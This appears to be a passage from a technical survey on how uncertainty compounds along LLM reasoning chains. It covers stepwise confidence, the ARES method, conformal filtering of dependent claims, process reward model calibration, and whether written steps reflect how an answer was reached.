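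*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an algebra example in which errors of different kinds build on each other. A model miscopies the problem's equation *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5 as *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 3/5. It then makes an arithmetic mistake and derives 5*x* = 9*x* − 20 instead of 5*x* = 9*x* − 21. It correctly solves that equation to get *x* = 5, which is wrong only because of the earlier errors.

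The method for biographies rewrites each claim so that it stands alone, then asks the model about it in a fresh question. Doing this to the last step of the multiplication gives "What is 47 × 86?", which is the original problem and just as hard to check. "What is 3,760 + 282?" is easier, but answering it doesn't check either product.

Answer frequency is also harder to use, because another sample might calculate 50 × 86 − 3 × 86 and never mention 3,760, although both methods are valid. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that steps have no clean boundaries, so it is unclear what to compare. One remedy it describes is to keep the solution up to a given step, generate the next part several times, and count how many continuations are consistent with the original step. This shows whether the model would take the same step again, but it doesn't check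 whether the earlier steps are right. For example, if 272 is already in the text, nearly every continuation will reach 4,032.

### How confidence combines along a chain

Suppose a model has 0.98 confidence in the first product. It has 0.97 confidence in the second, given that the first is right, and 0.96 in the sum, given that both products are right. The chance that all three steps are right is

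0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.91.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that this doesn't require independent errors, because each number already accounts for the earlier steps. The ten biographical claims in the previous section, by contrast, had separate confidence values, so the chance that all were true depended on how their errors were related.

If correct steps guarantee a correct answer, as they do here, 0.91 is a lower bound on the chance that the final answer is right. The chance can be higher because errors can cancel. For example, 3,750 and 292 also add up to 4,042. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, found that in 60 of 879 school word problems, a model reached the right answer despite flawed steps. In one, the model assumed two people were 5 and 15 years old, which the problem didn't say, but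 the answer depended only on the sum of their ages.

Multiplying can give a badly wrong result if the confidence in each step ignores the others. Lin, Lan and colleagues imagine two steps that both succeed if the same coin lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 in each is perfectly calibrated and the product is 0.25, but both steps succeed half the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the product is still 0.25, and they never both succeed. In general, for steps with success rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> and correlation *ρ*,

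chance that both succeed = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ* √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

Differences in difficulty between problems produce a milder version of the same effect. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right on easy problems and 95% on hard ones, and half of its problems are easy. Each step, taken alone, has a 97% chance of being right, and multiplying this over 50 steps gives a 22% chance of a solution with no errors. But the actual share of solutions with no errors is 61% on easy problems and 8% on hard ones, or 34% overall. The correct confidence in a step, given that all earlier steps are right, rises from 97% at the first step to about 98.5% at the last, because a solution with no errors so far is more likely to be for an easy problem.

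As with the 20-step solution described earlier, small errors in confidence grow quickly along a chain, even when every value is conditional on the earlier steps:

| Steps | Whole chain right at 0.99 per step | Whole chain right at 0.97 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 91% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% |

A calibration error of 0.02 would be an excellent result on short factual questions, but it compounds over a long chain of reasoning. If a model gives each of 50 steps a 0.99 probability of being correct when it should give 0.97, it overstates the chance of a flawless solution by 39 percentage points. The error is also hard to detect, since 100 checked steps would contain about three mistakes instead of one.

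*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that, by the same arithmetic, small gains in accuracy per step allow much longer tasks. If every step is equally likely to be right, independently of the others, a model has a 50% chance of finishing about 23 steps without error at 97% accuracy, 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Real models' accuracy isn't constant, and they sometimes correct their own mistakes. When they do, the answer can be far more likely to be right than every step leading to it.

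*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) keeps errors from accumulating by dividing a task into the smallest possible steps. An even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake requires an error rate below about 0.7 per million. The method can reach such rates by sampling each step repeatedly, but only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

### Judging a step only on sound premises

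A language model that reads a whole solution at once often accepts a step because it follows from an earlier mistake. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* presents ARES, a method designed to prevent this. A language model estimates the probability that a step follows from a set of premises. ARES then adds the step to the premises with that probability and moves on to the next step. It repeats the whole process many times, and a step's score is its average probability over these runs.

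In the multiplication example, suppose the first product passes in 98% of runs and the second in 97%, and the sum scores 0.96 when both products are available and 0 otherwise. The sum's overall score is then 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96, the same 0.91 as before. If the second product were wrong and never passed, the sum would score 0 even if the addition itself were correct.

The researchers tested ARES on artificial logic problems with a rule removed, which left every later step in the chain unsupported. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged steps that are errors with the share of errors flagged, and averaged the scores for sound and unsound steps. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, ARES scored at least 89% on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%.

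On more natural reasoning, ARES had little or no advantage. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it scored 0.640 on one benchmark, against 0.643 for judging the whole chain at once. On another it scored 0.708, against 0.699 for judging each step given everything before it. With the smaller Qwen3-4B as the judge, it scored lower than the best alternative on both. The researchers explain that these datasets contain few propagated errors and that those errors aren't always labeled.

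ARES also guarantees that, for a ten-step chain, 265 runs are enough to put every estimated score within 0.1 of its true average with 90% probability. But that average still comes from the judge's own probabilities, so more runs won't correct the scores if the judge is overconfident.

### Filtering steps together with what they depend on

Conformal filtering, which deletes doubtful claims so that a chosen share of texts contains no errors, needs a similar change. If a filter deleted the step 47 × 6 = 282 but kept the sum that uses 282, a reader would have no reason to accept that number. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require each remaining claim to follow from the claims before it, the problem and accepted background knowledge.

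GPT-4o draws a graph showing which claims depend on which. For each possible threshold, the method removes the claims whose risk is above it, then every claim that depends on a removed one. It chooses the final threshold using checked examples, as with biographies. The guarantee holds even if the graphs are poor, but the method may then have to remove more claims.

On GPT-4's solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, the method made 90% of filtered solutions coherent and correct while keeping close to 80% of the claims. Filtering claims independently missed its targets under this stricter definition. The researchers also tried to draw graphs for biographies, but the graphs were nonsensical and contained loops, because biographical facts mostly don't follow from one another.

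A filtered solution can be free of errors and still lack the final answer. At the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free solutions contained a correct final answer. The filtered solutions were more useful as a starting point. When the researchers asked GPT to complete them, 11% of the results contained errors, compared with 17% after independent filtering and 28% without any filtered text.

Meeting stricter targets means discarding many more claims. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, applied the method to 202 MATH problems that GPT-5-mini had solved, with an average of 7.3 claims per solution. Before filtering, 81% of the solutions were entirely correct. With a target of 97%, the original method kept an average of 0.73 claims per solution. Their version, which learns how to score claims, kept 1.76 and came within half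 a percentage point of the target, but it still discarded about three-quarters of the claims, most of them correct. At targets of 98% and above, their version rejected everything, partly because so few of the checked solutions contained errors that could be used to set a threshold.

The learned scores help most when a correct solution is unusual. In one problem, all 12 claims were right, but the solution used Vieta's formulas, which rarely appeared in the model's other samples. Scoring by frequency deleted all 12 claims, while the learned scoring kept nine, partly because it used each claim's position in the chain and its connections to other claims. Hittesdorf and colleagues warn that such features may work less well on reasoning that is well structured but wrong.

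Filtering can also happen while the model is still writing. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, estimate the risk of the solution so far and stop when it crosses a threshold. They add a penalty for each new step to keep the risk score from falling back below the threshold. With a 90% target on MATH, 90.8% of the outputs contained no false steps, compared with 62.4% for the method that treats claims as independent. But the outputs kept only 35% of the steps on average. A method that stops early can't keep sound steps that come after a doubtful one, even if they don't depend on it.

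### What a step scorer's number means

Developers often use a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution, to choose among several attempts at a problem. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) interpret its score as the probability that the solving model will eventually reach the right answer from that point. This differs from the probability that the step is right, because a weak model may begin a hard problem correctly and still have little chance of finishing it. Multiplying these scores along a chain would also be wrong, because each score already includes the risk from all later steps.

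To test a widely used scorer, the researchers had each solving model continue from many partial solutions and counted how often it succeeded. They then retrained the scorer's final layer on problems from the MATH training set. The table shows the scorer's calibration error before and after retraining.

| Solving model | Error on MATH-500 | Error on AIME | AIME answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.236 → 0.004 | 0.4% |
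| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 → 0.152 | 0.284 → 0.078 | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.355 → 0.098 | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.508 → 0.069 | 14.1% |

Before the correction, the scorer was far too optimistic, especially on the harder AIME problems. The corrected figures look excellent, but the last column is a reason for caution. A scorer that always predicted failure on AIME would have an error roughly equal to the share of right answers, and the corrected scorer clearly beat that only for the last model.

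Some of the correction's benefit carried over to AIME. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gets 80% of MATH-500 right, so a constant prediction of 80% would have been about 71 points too high on AIME. The corrected scorer gave lower scores on these much harder problems. Its calibration error doesn't measure whether it also scored AIME solutions higher when they were more likely to succeed.

Calibration matters here because the researchers used the scores to decide how many attempts to make. To have a 99% chance of at least one right answer, a model needs two attempts if each has a 90% chance of success, and 44 if each has a 10% chance. With the uncorrected scores, the system made only about one of the 64 allowed attempts per MATH-500 problem and lost nearly all the benefit of retrying. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a newer correction further reduces calibration error on both sets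 of problems, at least for some scorers.

A correction fitted on problems of mixed difficulty can fail on hard ones. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge that scored whole answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones well on hard problems, with an AUROC of 0.89. But it was overconfident on them, although it had been slightly underconfident on the full training set. Its average estimated probability that an answer was right was 0.28, when only 17% were right.

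Confidence based on token probabilities has a related problem within a single solution. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that this confidence was less well calibrated at later steps, while its average level hardly changed. The study compared each step's confidence with whether the final answer was right, so it didn't test whether confidence matches the accuracy of individual steps.

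### Confidence in the steps or in the whole solution

High confidence in an answer doesn't guarantee that the steps leading to it are right, as *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) notes. But scoring each step doesn't always find more errors than scoring the whole solution. Mavi and colleagues compared the two approaches on GSM8K word problems, which took about five steps each, and on CoQA conversations, which each have about 13 questions on a given text. The step-by-step approach flagged the whole response if any step was doubtful. The table shows how well each approach separated flawless responses from flawed ones.

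| Source of confidence | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, steps | CoQA, whole | CoQA, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answering model's stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Scorer trained on labeled examples | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |

Scoring individual steps helped every method on CoQA, where each step answers a separate question, much like the claims in a biography. On GSM8K, the trained scorer improved, but GPT-4.1 mini did much worse on steps than on whole solutions. It may have been able to solve these problems itself and compare answers, which helps less with a single intermediate step. Flagging a whole solution whenever one step looks doubtful also raises the false alarm rate. A judge that wrongly flags 10% of correct steps, with independent errors, will flag 41% of correct five-step solutions.

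Scoring steps also helped the trained scorer detect right answers with flawed reasoning, raising its detection rate from 37% to 60% of the 60 cases. GPT-4.1 mini's rate fell from 50% to 30% when it scored steps. These comparisons measure discrimination rather than calibration, so even the best scorer's values might need correcting before anyone could multiply them along a chain.

### Steps that did not produce the answer

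Another objection to checking written steps is that the model may have settled on its answer before writing them. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) describes a way to investigate this by adding the written steps one at a time and measuring, after each one, the probability the model gives to its eventual answer. If the probability starts high and barely changes, the steps may only be justifying a choice the model had already made.

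Written steps can show that an answer is right even if the model didn't use them to reach it. A model might recall that 47 × 86 is 4,042 and then write out three steps it never used, but those steps still establish the result if someone has checked them and together they are enough to prove it. However, if the steps played no part in producing the answer, finding them sound is only weak evidence that the model's unwritten method is reliable and will work on the next problem.

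Machine-checked proofs go further by replacing confidence in each step with an outside check. A program accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. In 2009, for example, researchers completed a machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, a small operating system kernel, matches its specification. People still have to check that the property proved is the one they care about.
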